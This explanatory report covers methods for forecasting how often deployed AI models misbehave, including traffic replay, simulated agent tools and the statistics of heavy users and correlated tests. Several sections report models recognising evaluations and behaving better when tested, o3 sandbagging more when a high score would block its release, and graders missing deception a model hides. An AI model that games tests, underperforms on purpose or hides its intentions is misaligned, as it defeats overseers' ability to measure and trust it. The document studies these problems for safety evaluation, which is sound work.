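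Common behaviours count for most of the score because q multiplies the logarithm, and three of them largely decided the result. Counting 0.00001 as one point, the simulation scored 100 points worse than the simple assumption on fabricated facts and 57 worse on calculator hacking, but 97 better on lying about tools. Over all 20 categories, it scored 65 points worse. Without fabricated facts, it would have scored 35 points better, so the test gives little reason to prefer either method.

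OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered, but according to the paper, the researchers registered two sets. They registered the first before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. They later found and corrected a mistake that had favoured their method. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Even before that correction, neither registered set had shown a significant gain over the previous model's rates.

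### Predicting which way a rate will move

A developer deciding on a release may care less about the exact rate of a behaviour than about whether it will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation predicted the direction of change with how well OpenAI's Challenging Prompts did. Challenging Prompts is a set of real user queries that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the forbidden-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

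Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. In the 14 comparisons where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine. Some of those changes were tiny (one was from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000), so their direction means little.

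Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is easier than predicting the rate itself because some errors cancel. If the simulated environment halves the rate of hateful replies for both the old model and the new one, it still shows correctly which model has the higher rate. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of hateful replies rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

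The simulation also predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than the previous model's rates did in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. However, this groups the categories by how much their rates turned out to change, which the developer does not know before release. Using the previous model's rates amounts to forecasting no change, which is bound to be more accurate in categories that changed less.

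Challenging Prompts also did worse than the simulation at predicting rates. To turn a test score into a real-world rate, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the scores and rates of three earlier models. The simulation was more accurate than these forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers had corrected an error in this calculation after seeing the outcomes, and they do not count the result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

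The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one real success. GPT-5.1 introduced calculator hacking, and when the researchers later replayed traffic from before its release, they found that the audit would have caught the behaviour. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is limited evidence that the audit would catch something rarer.

### Separating the two sources of error

The forecast for GPT-5.4 could be wrong because people sent GPT-5.4 different queries from those they had sent GPT-5.2, or because GPT-5.4 answered differently in the simulation. Williams and colleagues separated these causes once GPT-5.4 had traffic of its own. For each behaviour they had three rates:

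- F, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's old conversations in the simulation
- R, from GPT-5.4 answering its own users' conversations in the simulation
- P, the real rate, from GPT-5.4's live answers

The model and the simulated environment are the same for F and R, so a difference between them comes from the conversations. R and P share the same source of conversations, so a difference between them comes from the environment. The overall error is the product of the two:

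F/P = (F/R) × (R/P).

Errors from the old conversations and from the environment can cancel out. If the conversations double the forecast and the environment halves it, the forecast will be right by luck, and the next one may be wrong.

The simulated environment caused the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. They suspect the main reason was that the simulation ran the model through different software from the live product. They say they have since fixed this. A behaviour that depends on a web browser would be especially sensitive to such differences.

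OpenAI calls this good news because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. For these forecasts, the assumption that the model behaves the same in testing as in use was less accurate than the assumption about the query mix. But the analysis covers only one release, in which the old and new models were similar and had much the same uses. It also needs traffic from the new model, so a developer cannot run it before release to find out how far to trust a forecast.

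### The mix also drifts between releases

Williams and colleagues also measured weekly rates for each behaviour and found that the median variation during one model's time in service was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Switching models mattered more only among the largest changes. The comparison is rough because OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during each deployment, so some of the variation within a deployment may come from those changes rather than from users.

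If users do cause much of it, the age of the replayed conversations matters. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026, 40 days before the start of the period used for GPT-5.4 outcomes (12 to 26 March). The researchers had used a long period of traffic to get broad coverage and smooth out seasonal effects, but in hindsight they think the most recent traffic alone might have given better forecasts.

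### Old public chats as a substitute

Outside researchers have no access to private ChatGPT traffic. The closest public substitute is WildChat, whose creators collected conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which model had the lower failure rate in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

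In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five OpenAI models, 95% of WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is decent for conversations about two years old. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on these conversations at close to its real rate, although nobody had seen the behaviour when the users wrote their messages. A failure that comes from the model's training can appear in many kinds of conversation, so an old sample may still reveal it.

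WildChat did much worse for behaviours tied to *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Sheahan and Carroll counted six such categories, including fabricated facts and lying about tools, and report errors about 37 times those of the other categories. They also report an average error factor of only 3.6 for all the dishonesty categories together, so the two figures probably use different measures and the exact size of the gap is unclear. The gap exists because WildChat conversations were mostly short. About two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

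Outsiders also cannot see a model's full reasoning, which the grader used to judge whether the model had been dishonest. In the main study, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the dishonesty categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. All these comparisons involve OpenAI models, and WildChat is old ChatGPT traffic, so predictions based on it may be less accurate for other companies' models.

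### When a model recognises a test

A broken browser can change a model's answers even when its reasoning shows no sign of anything unusual. A model may also answer differently because it recognises or suspects that it is being tested. How much this evaluation awareness distorts a forecast depends on how often it occurs in the test and in real use.

Suppose that a model fails at rate a when it takes a query for a test and at rate b when it takes it for real use. Let t be the share of test queries that it takes for tests, and u the share of real queries that it takes for tests. If nothing else differs, then

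measured rate = ta + (1 − t)b,

real rate = ua + (1 − u)b,

real rate − measured rate = (t − u)(b − a).

The forecast is therefore wrong only if the model both distinguishes tests from real use (t differs from u) and behaves differently as a result (b differs from a).

Williams and colleagues measured something close to t and u. They gave complete conversations involving GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or real use. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. It appeared to rely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

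According to OpenAI, the model classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. If a model fails once per 100,000 replies when it classifies a conversation as a test and ten times when it does not, a traditional test that it recognises 99% of the time would measure 1.1 failures per 100,000. The rate would be 9.5 in both real use and replayed traffic. So a developer who replays real conversations can get the right rate without knowing how much the model changes its behaviour in tests.

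The argument has some weak points. The detector read finished conversations and answered a direct question about them, so its answers may not match what GPT-5.2 would notice while writing a reply. The averages could also hide suspicion concentrated in the few conversations that matter most. If a model took nearly all requests for weapons advice for tests in the replay but not in real use, the overall figures might barely differ.

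This check is also limited because the replayed conversations came from GPT-5.2 itself. In a real forecast, a new model would continue a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) found that which model wrote a conversation affects whether other models take it for a test. Replacing up to the last nine messages did not remove the effect. The paper recommends using conversations from the same model family as the model under test, as OpenAI's forecasts did.

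Li and colleagues also measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use on a broader set of conversations. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model outscored its older ones. Many tests are therefore recognisable, though less obvious than those in OpenAI's comparison.

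### Recognising a test and acting on it

The detector figures measure t and u but not b − a, the change in behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) similarly distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so in the reasoning, and acting on that recognition.

A model can recognize a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. In every model, they could distinguish test prompts from real ones using a simple measurement of internal activity. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would contain one. A developer who searches a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested could therefore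 miss most cases where the model recognizes a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it covers, and warns that monitoring a model's output will miss any awareness the model acts on but doesn't state.

Some of the best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that alter its internal activity. In an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if recognising tests had been making it behave better. But suppressing those features might also have increased misbehaviour by making the model less wary in general. According to *Tracing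 Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, researchers at the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute similarly concluded that stated awareness of being tested makes newer open models look safer than they are.

A simpler experiment had a less clear result. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 35 open models and varied only the framing. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Both statements seem to have made the models more cautious. The drop to 13.2% fits the idea that models behave better in tests, but tests would look too safe only if the models complied more when told that the situation was real than when told about the grader, and they complied slightly less, by one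 percentage point.

The kind of test that a model suspects also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests at a rate 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. A model that suspects an instruction-following test could therefore raise the measured failure rate and make the forecast too high.

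More reasoning about tests does not always change what a model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its training. They looked for *metagaming*, their term for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. In one test, which gave the model a reason to misreport its answers to a safety board, metagaming increased during training but the rate of misbehaviour did not change significantly overall. In another, where a high score would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of attempts between a late stage of that training and the released model, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

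Researchers disagree on how large the effect usually is. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff that, according to its title, found that evaluation awareness has limited effect on behaviour. They also report that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model so often stated that it was being tested. The evidence so far suggests that b − a varies with the model and the test, and can be positive, negative or close to zero. A developer cannot correct a traditional test with a single standard adjustment, which makes it more attractive to keep t close to u by replaying real traffic.

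### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model is an agent. One coding task can involve hundreds of steps in which the agent reads files, runs programs and contacts other services, and each result affects the next step. The files and services may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk causing the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

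Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5 as the new model. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model several sources of information:

- the record of the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result
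- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could actually run some commands
- a database of past commands and the responses to them
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

They then showed another model, the discriminator, the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. Without the extra information, the discriminator mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of the extra information, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

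This is a strong result, but the discriminator was based on GPT-5.4, and a better one might detect differences that it missed. Simulated and real sessions can also look equally realistic but contain failures at different rates. OpenAI checked this more directly by replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself. The simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, though only just within the margins of error according to OpenAI. The replay used only employees' sessions that had a complete record of the code, so the public's use of agents could be harder to simulate.

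### What old conversations cannot contain

Williams and colleagues say the method does not suit very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. For such failures, OpenAI recommends adversarial testing and targeted analysis alongside the simulation. The researchers also suggest replaying a larger share of risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, which can help only if some of the old conversations trigger the failure.

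The method is also limited by what graders can detect. They identify many kinds of deception by reading the model's reasoning, so they could miss deception if a future model reasons less openly or learns to hide its intentions. The forecast and the later check use the same grader, so both would miss any failure it cannot detect, and the two rates could agree even though both are wrong.

New tools, outside events and the seasons can change what people ask for. The researchers tested the method on successive models in one series and say their results are not evidence that it would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, if a new model could make payments, its predecessor's conversations would contain few requests to send money, and replaying them would provide little information about how often the new model would send money to the wrong person.

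## When a few users send much of the traffic

When a tester replays messages picked at random, heavy users have the same weight as in live traffic. Someone who sent a thousand messages will, on average, account for a thousand times as many messages in the sample as someone who sent one. Many other tests sample people instead. A company may invite a few hundred volunteers to try a model before release, or pay testers to write the same number of prompts each. If every tester counts equally, the result is the failure rate for the average user, which can be very different from the failure rate for the average query.

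### The average user and the average query

Let user i send Nᵢ queries in a month, and let rᵢ be the model's failure rate on that user's queries. The expected number of failures is the sum of Nᵢrᵢ over all users, and the number of queries is the sum of Nᵢ. Dividing both sums by the number of users turns them into averages over users, for which E is the usual symbol, so

per-query rate = E[Nr] / E[N].

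The covariance of N and r is positive when people who send more queries than average also tend to have higher failure rates, and negative when they tend to have lower ones. Its definition is

Cov(N, r) = E[Nr] − E[N]E[r].

Solving this for E[Nr] and dividing by E[N] gives

per-query rate = E[r] + Cov(N, r) / E[N].

The first term, E[r], is the average user's rate, with each user counted once. A test that samples users equally estimates this term but omits the second, the covariance term. Its forecast is too low if heavy users are riskier and too high if they are safer. If usage and risk are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the two averages are equal, no matter how much usage varies between users.

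Suppose a service has 1,000 users of two types:

| | Users | Queries each | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 990 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Heavy users | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |

The ten heavy users send 91% of the queries and encounter nearly all of the failures. The failure rate averages 2 in 100,000 across users but 91 in 100,000 across queries, about 46 times as high. The covariance term contributes 89 of the 91.

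If the two groups swapped failure rates, the service would have about 11 failures instead of 100. The average user's rate would be 99 in 100,000, but the per-query rate would be 10 in 100,000, so a forecast from a test that sampled users equally would be about ten times too high.

In the original example, the 100 failures reach only about ten people. A heavy user can expect ten failures a month, while a light user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing even one. If each failure instead reached a user picked at random from the thousand, about 95 people would see at least one. A developer who knows only the number of failures can't tell how many people they affect.

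### What a small beta test would find

Suppose the company picks 50 of the 1,000 users at random for a beta test and records everything they send for a month. The chance that the group contains none of the ten heavy users is about 0.95 to the tenth power, or 60%. A group with no heavy users sends 500 queries and will almost certainly see no failures. Even if the company could measure that group's failure rate exactly, it would get 1 in 100,000, which is 91 times too low.

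If the group contains exactly one heavy user, that person sends 10,000 of its 10,490 queries, and the expected rate is 95 in 100,000, close to the truth. A second or third heavy user barely changes the rate. The test is therefore either about right or far too low. Averaged over many such tests, the expected rate is 39 in 100,000, less than half the true rate. The company would need about 260 testers, a quarter of everyone who uses the service, to have a 95% chance of including at least one heavy user.

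### The effective number of users

A simple measure of concentration is the *effective number of users*,

(N₁ + N₂ + …)² / (N₁² + N₂² + …).

This equals the number of users if everyone sends the same number of queries, and is close to 1 if one person sends almost all of them. In the example it is about 12, although the service has 1,000 users.

The measure also indicates how much the overall failure rate varies by chance. If failure rates differ between users but are unrelated to how much each user sends, the overall rate varies as much as it would with 12 users who all sent the same amount. Replacing a few of the heavy users could change the overall rate considerably.

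Concentration can also widen a replay's margin of error. In the earlier example of 24 failures in 200,000 replayed replies, the standard error of 2.4 per 100,000 is correct only if the failures were independent. If three users had produced eight failures each, it would be about 6.9 per 100,000. A random sample of 200,000 ChatGPT replies will seldom include many from the same person, because the service has hundreds of millions of users. The problem is more serious for services that sell model access to other companies for use in their software.

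*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers billions of requests made over four months to such a service, run by the Chinese company Alibaba. It groups some of them by client, which could be one person or an application with many users. Over 48 hours, 29 of the 2,412 clients of one small language model sent 90% of its requests. Even if those 29 had sent equal amounts, the effective number of clients would have been only about 36. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, ten of 25,913 clients sent half of the requests, so the effective number was at most about 40.

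A few clients could also change the mix of requests. Most of the large clients that Xiang and colleagues examined kept sending similar requests, but in varying numbers. When one client with short prompts became busier in the early morning, the average prompt length for the whole model fell. Similarly, if a client with an unusual failure rate became busier, the model's overall failure rate would change even if no client changed what it asked.

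### Accounts are not always people

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a longer record from a commercial platform that runs thousands of models. It covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users between April 2025 and April 2026, an average of more than 19,000 requests each. Most users sent relatively few, and a small number sent very many, often to many different models. Many popular models received most of their traffic from relatively few users. The researchers suggest that the heaviest users may be automated applications, agents or proxy services that pass on other people's requests. Part of the concentration comes from private models that only a small group can use.

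Even a single session can carry a lot of traffic. *SMetric* (2026) reports that in two records of model use, the largest 25% of sessions accounted for more than 80% of the tokens (the word fragments a model processes).

A proxy service makes many people look like one heavy user, but automated traffic can make one user look like many if it comes from many internet addresses. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found signs of this in WildChat-4.8M, a larger version of the public chat collection that outside researchers have used for replays. WildChat does not identify users by account, so they treated each scrambled internet address as a person. The numbers of conversations and distinct addresses both rose sharply later in the collection period. Much of the increase came from prompts built on identical templates, for tasks such as translation or labelling names in a text.

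Templated prompts make up 39% of the dataset, and one template accounts for 200,698 conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided most of this traffic by using only data from before September 2024. They also removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks or were unusually busy. These were about 0.17% of all addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, or 21% of the total. A researcher who counted every remaining address as a separate person could still mistake one automated program for thousands of independent users.

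WildChat also over-represents heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson compared it with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that the topics and purposes in WildChat were closest to those of Copilot's most active users. Someone who uses WildChat to forecast an ordinary chatbot's failure rate may therefore give heavy users too much weight, even after removing the automated traffic.

### When averages settle slowly

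In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, a few very large values make up much of the total. A common example is the *power law*, in which the share of users who send more than x queries is proportional to x to the power −α. A smaller α means very heavy users are more common. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and if α is 1 or less, the average is infinite too.

If the variance is finite, the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of users sampled, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many users. When α is 1.5, the error shrinks with the cube root, so the same improvement takes 1,000 times as many.

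Suppose a million users follow this power law and each sends at least one query in a month. They average three each, or 3 million in total, and the busiest user sends roughly 10,000. If the model fails once in 100,000 queries, about 30 failures occur that month. If it instead fails on one in 100 of the busiest user's queries, that user adds about 100 failures, and the month's failure rate is more than four times as high. The rate drops again if that user leaves, even though the model and the other 999,999 users haven't changed.

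Use of a real service can't follow a power law without limit, because people have limited time and services cap their use. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the number of days people used Copilot over six months in 2024 followed a power law that fell off more steeply among the heaviest users. With a limit on use, the variance is finite, but an average converges at the usual rate only once the sample is large enough to include users near the limit. Counting days of use is also a poor way to measure the most extreme users, who may send thousands of messages in a day.

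An older example comes from Chai, an app where people talk to fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, report the lengths of 531,044 conversations on 25 October 2022. Half had ten messages or fewer, 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. These figures imply that the longest 1.2% of conversations contained at least twice as many messages in total as the shortest half. A test that gave every conversation equal weight would largely miss the long ones.

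Irvine and colleagues found that the number of conversations of a given length fell roughly as the length to the power −1.8. They therefore calculated average length only from conversations of up to 100 messages, reasoning that an average doesn't converge when the variance is undefined. In fact, an average can converge despite infinite variance, though slowly, as long as the mean is finite. Here the mean is infinite too, because an exponent of −1.8 corresponds to an α of 0.8, so they did need some kind of limit. The limit does little harm when measuring how engaging a chatbot is, but when forecasting failures it would remove the conversations that contain much of the traffic.

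### Whether heavy users see more failures

When usage is unequal, a test that weights users equally is biased only if the model fails at a different rate for heavy users. One reason to expect a higher rate is that safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* gives the example of a model that first directs a suicidal user to a helpline but, after many messages over a long period, gives an answer that breaks its rules. Attackers who keep trying until something works are also heavy users, and the model fails at a high rate for them. But experienced users may write clearer requests and get fewer bad answers.

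The best evidence on ChatGPT concerns emotional use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, analysed more than 3 million conversations. It compared heavy users of the voice mode with randomly chosen voice users, using an AI model to look for signs such as loneliness, dependence or the use of pet names. Every sign was more common in heavy users' conversations, and some were more than twice as common.

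The signs were also concentrated within the heavy group. Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, the majority showed most signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth of users for each sign showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations.

Phang and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial, which 981 people completed. Those who used ChatGPT longest showed more of the signs and reported more emotional dependence. The researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text and to different kinds of task, but people chose how much extra time to spend, so the trial doesn't show whether heavy use caused the dependence. In the trial, a single flagged message was enough to flag a conversation, so long conversations were also more likely to be flagged.

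These signs describe the conversation, not failures of the model. But if a model is more likely to fail in emotionally intense conversations, the results imply a positive covariance between usage and failure rate, so a test that weighted every user equally would understate the overall failure rate.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a rough picture of concentration across all users. It estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages.

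ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day would average 17.5 a week per person even if a billion people used it each week. If the messages showing attachment were spread randomly across users, about 0.5% of users would send at least one in a week, more than three times the share OpenAI estimates. The messages must therefore be concentrated among fewer people, who send an average of about 3.5 each that week. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for psychosis or mania. These figures are rough, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. They again measure users' condition, not the quality of the model's replies. OpenAI says its latest models at the time were more than 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations, so the weakening of safeguards in such conversations may have become less important.

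For ordinary tasks, users who send more queries may have lower failure rates. Hicke and Tomlinson studied about 12,000 Copilot users, sampled across all levels of activity. An AI model judged whether each conversation completed the user's task. The most active group had higher completion rates for most kinds of task, by 19 percentage points for summaries and 15 for translation or conversion. If an unfinished task counts as a failure, a test that weighted users equally would overstate the failure rate per query.

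The completion labels are not very reliable. When the two researchers labelled WildChat conversations themselves, they agreed with each other on only 62% of them. Conversations that the model labelled incomplete often had no clear task, such as one where the user wrote only "Hi". The result may therefore be partly due to active users making more specific requests.

In the same study, people who became heavy Copilot users differed from other users from their first conversations, and individuals changed little over time. Overall traffic changed about three times as much as individuals did, mainly because new users arrived with different habits. A beta test with the same volunteers could therefore run for months without showing how the query mix will change.

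None of these studies measures how policy violations or harmful replies are distributed across accounts. A developer would need that information to calculate the covariance for a safety forecast. A company that keeps account records could calculate the covariance from its own traffic.

### Reliability for a particular user

Zhao argues that reliability depends on the user and the use as well as the model. Two people can run the same program and face different chances of failure because one sends inputs that trigger a fault much more often, which means they have different operational profiles. They may also have different requirements, so that an answer good enough for one is a failure for the other. In the example with 1,000 users, the per-query failure rate of 91 in 100,000 is close to the rate heavy users experience but 91 times the rate for everyone else.

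On this view, a useful claim about reliability has to specify the users, their needs and what counts as a failure. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a company uses a model to answer billing disputes. The company would accept a version only if it could be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of its customers' conversations would contain a serious failure, such as materially wrong billing advice. A test of 119 independent conversations without a serious failure would meet this standard. If a handful of customers supplied all 119, the evidence would be much weaker, because conversations with the same customer are likely to succeed or fail together.

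A single light user sends too few queries for anyone to measure a rare failure rate. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 queries without a failure, which is 2,500 years of use at ten queries a month. Developers therefore have to group similar users, and Zhao suggests statistical models that use data from larger groups to improve the estimates for smaller ones. He presents this as a research agenda, not a tested method. He also treats safety and security as separate from reliability, because they require their own analysis of hazards and threats.

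A company that wants to know the total harm from its model still needs the per-query failure rate. Measuring the rate for each group of users also shows who encounters the failures.

### The direction of the error

The example with 1,000 users shows how the forecasts go wrong when heavy users are riskier. The table compares the true values with two shortcuts that both assume everyone sends the average number of queries. The first uses the average user's failure rate, and the second uses the correct per-query rate. For aggregate risk, all failure rates are divided by 1,000, because at the original rates at least one failure is almost certain.

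| | True value | Average user's rate | Correct per-query rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 queries | 91 | 2 | 91 |
| Users affected, out of 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 95 |
| Aggregate risk | 9.5% | 0.2% | 9.5% |

If heavy users are riskier than average, using the average user's rate makes all three forecasts too low. If they are safer, it makes the forecasts of the per-query rate and aggregate risk too high.

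Even with the correct per-query rate, the forecast overstates the number of people affected because it spreads the failures too evenly across users. Using each person's real query count would reduce the forecast from 95 people to 19, but that is still too high because heavy users also have a higher failure rate per query.

The aggregate risk in the last column is correct only because the ten heavy users are certain to be present. If the only risk instead came from one heavy user, who had a 10% chance of appearing in any month and, when present, encountered ten failures on average, the expected number of failures would be one a month. The usual formula would then give an aggregate risk of 63%, although the true figure would be about 10%. But a developer who measured the failure rate in a single month would have a 90% chance of finding no failures and forecasting zero risk.

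## When queries are linked to one another

In the last example, ten failures came together because one person sent all the queries behind them. Queries from different people can also be linked, in the sense that knowing one changes what a forecaster should expect of another. Links arise in several ways:

| Source of the link | What it links | How |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | Queries | A user sends the same request again after a refusal |
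| Copied prompts | Queries | Many people paste a jailbreak from the same web page |
| Shared templates | Queries | An application puts the same instructions around every user's text |
| One event | Queries | A news story leads many people to ask about the same thing |
| Long conversations | Queries and replies | The model's earlier replies become part of what it reads next |
| Agents with shared memory or messages | Queries and replies | One agent's output becomes another agent's input |

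Retries, copied prompts, templates and news events link only the queries. The model still generates each reply afresh, with the same elicitation probability each time. In long conversations and groups of agents, a reply also affects later queries, so one failure can make another more likely. A shared fault can link the replies to unrelated queries. For example, if an operator makes a mistake in the system prompt, replies to cooking and medical questions may start to fail at the same moment.

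Older software has similar problems. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) describe how a series of inputs can enter a region that a program handles badly and stay there for a while. For example, a sudden change in driving conditions could cause an autonomous vehicle to make several mistakes in a row. A failure can also corrupt the program's internal state, making another failure more likely.

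### Fewer first failures and larger bursts

Salako and Zhao use a model of linked outcomes by the statistician Klotz, which has two parameters. One is the overall failure rate, x. The other is λ, the probability that the next outcome after a failure is also a failure. If λ equals x, the outcomes are independent, and if λ is larger, failures cluster. To keep the overall rate at x, failures must then become rarer after a success, with probability (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). A run of n outcomes without a failure consists of one success followed by n − 1 more, so

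P(no failures) = (1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose a model fails on average once in 10,000 replies and answers 10,000 queries. The expected number of failures is one in every row of this table:

| Probability that a failure follows a failure (λ) | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures if there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (independent) | 63% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 2.5 |
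| 0.9 | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 99.5 |

As λ rises, the expected number of failures stays the same, but they occur in fewer, larger groups. If a company's staff can handle five failures a day and the model receives 10,000 queries a day, independent failures would exceed that limit on about 0.06% of days. With λ at 0.9, failures would exceed it on almost 6% of days, even though most days would have none.

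Links between queries are enough to produce bursts of harmful replies only if the shared elicitation probability is high enough. Suppose 20 people send the same prompt. If its elicitation probability is one in a million, two of them will almost never both get a harmful reply, and a statistical model that treats the queries as independent is accurate enough. If the probability is one half, ten of them will get a harmful reply on average.

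### What a clean run of linked tests establishes

Clustering also makes a set of tests with no failures less informative. If 3,000 independent tests produce no failures, they rule out failure rates above about 0.1% at 95% confidence. When failures are rare, n linked tests are about as informative as (1 − λ)n independent ones. With λ at 0.9, 3,000 linked tests are therefore equivalent to about 300 independent ones, and finding no failures rules out only rates above about 1%.

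If a benchmark has 3,000 prompts built from 150 templates, and all the prompts from a template pass or fail together, the tester has only 150 independent results. Even if every prompt passes, the tester can rule out only failure rates above about 2%.

In the extreme case, where λ equals 1, every test repeats the outcome of the first, so the chance of a clean run is 1 − x, however long the run. A program that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass any number of such tests 99.99% of the time.

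A tester seldom knows λ. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how to allow for doubt about whether tests are independent. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with probabilities for the possible failure rates and revises them as results come in. Few assessors can justify a complete set of these starting probabilities. In the *conservative* version, the assessor states only a few beliefs, considers every set of probabilities consistent with them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of those sets supports.

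Suppose that a program may fail at most once in 10,000 uses. Before testing, an assessor is 75% confident that it does much better and fails at most once in 100,000. These figures come from an example in the later of the two papers. Suppose also, for illustration, that she gives a 5% probability to the tests being positively correlated, meaning that λ is greater than x. Salako and Zhao's formula then gives these minimum levels of confidence that the program meets the requirement:

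| Tests without a failure | Certain that tests are independent | 5% belief in positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 0.07% |

The last column rises at first and then falls towards zero, even though every test succeeded. Salako and Zhao prove that this fall eventually happens if the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation, unless she also thinks the program might be free of faults.

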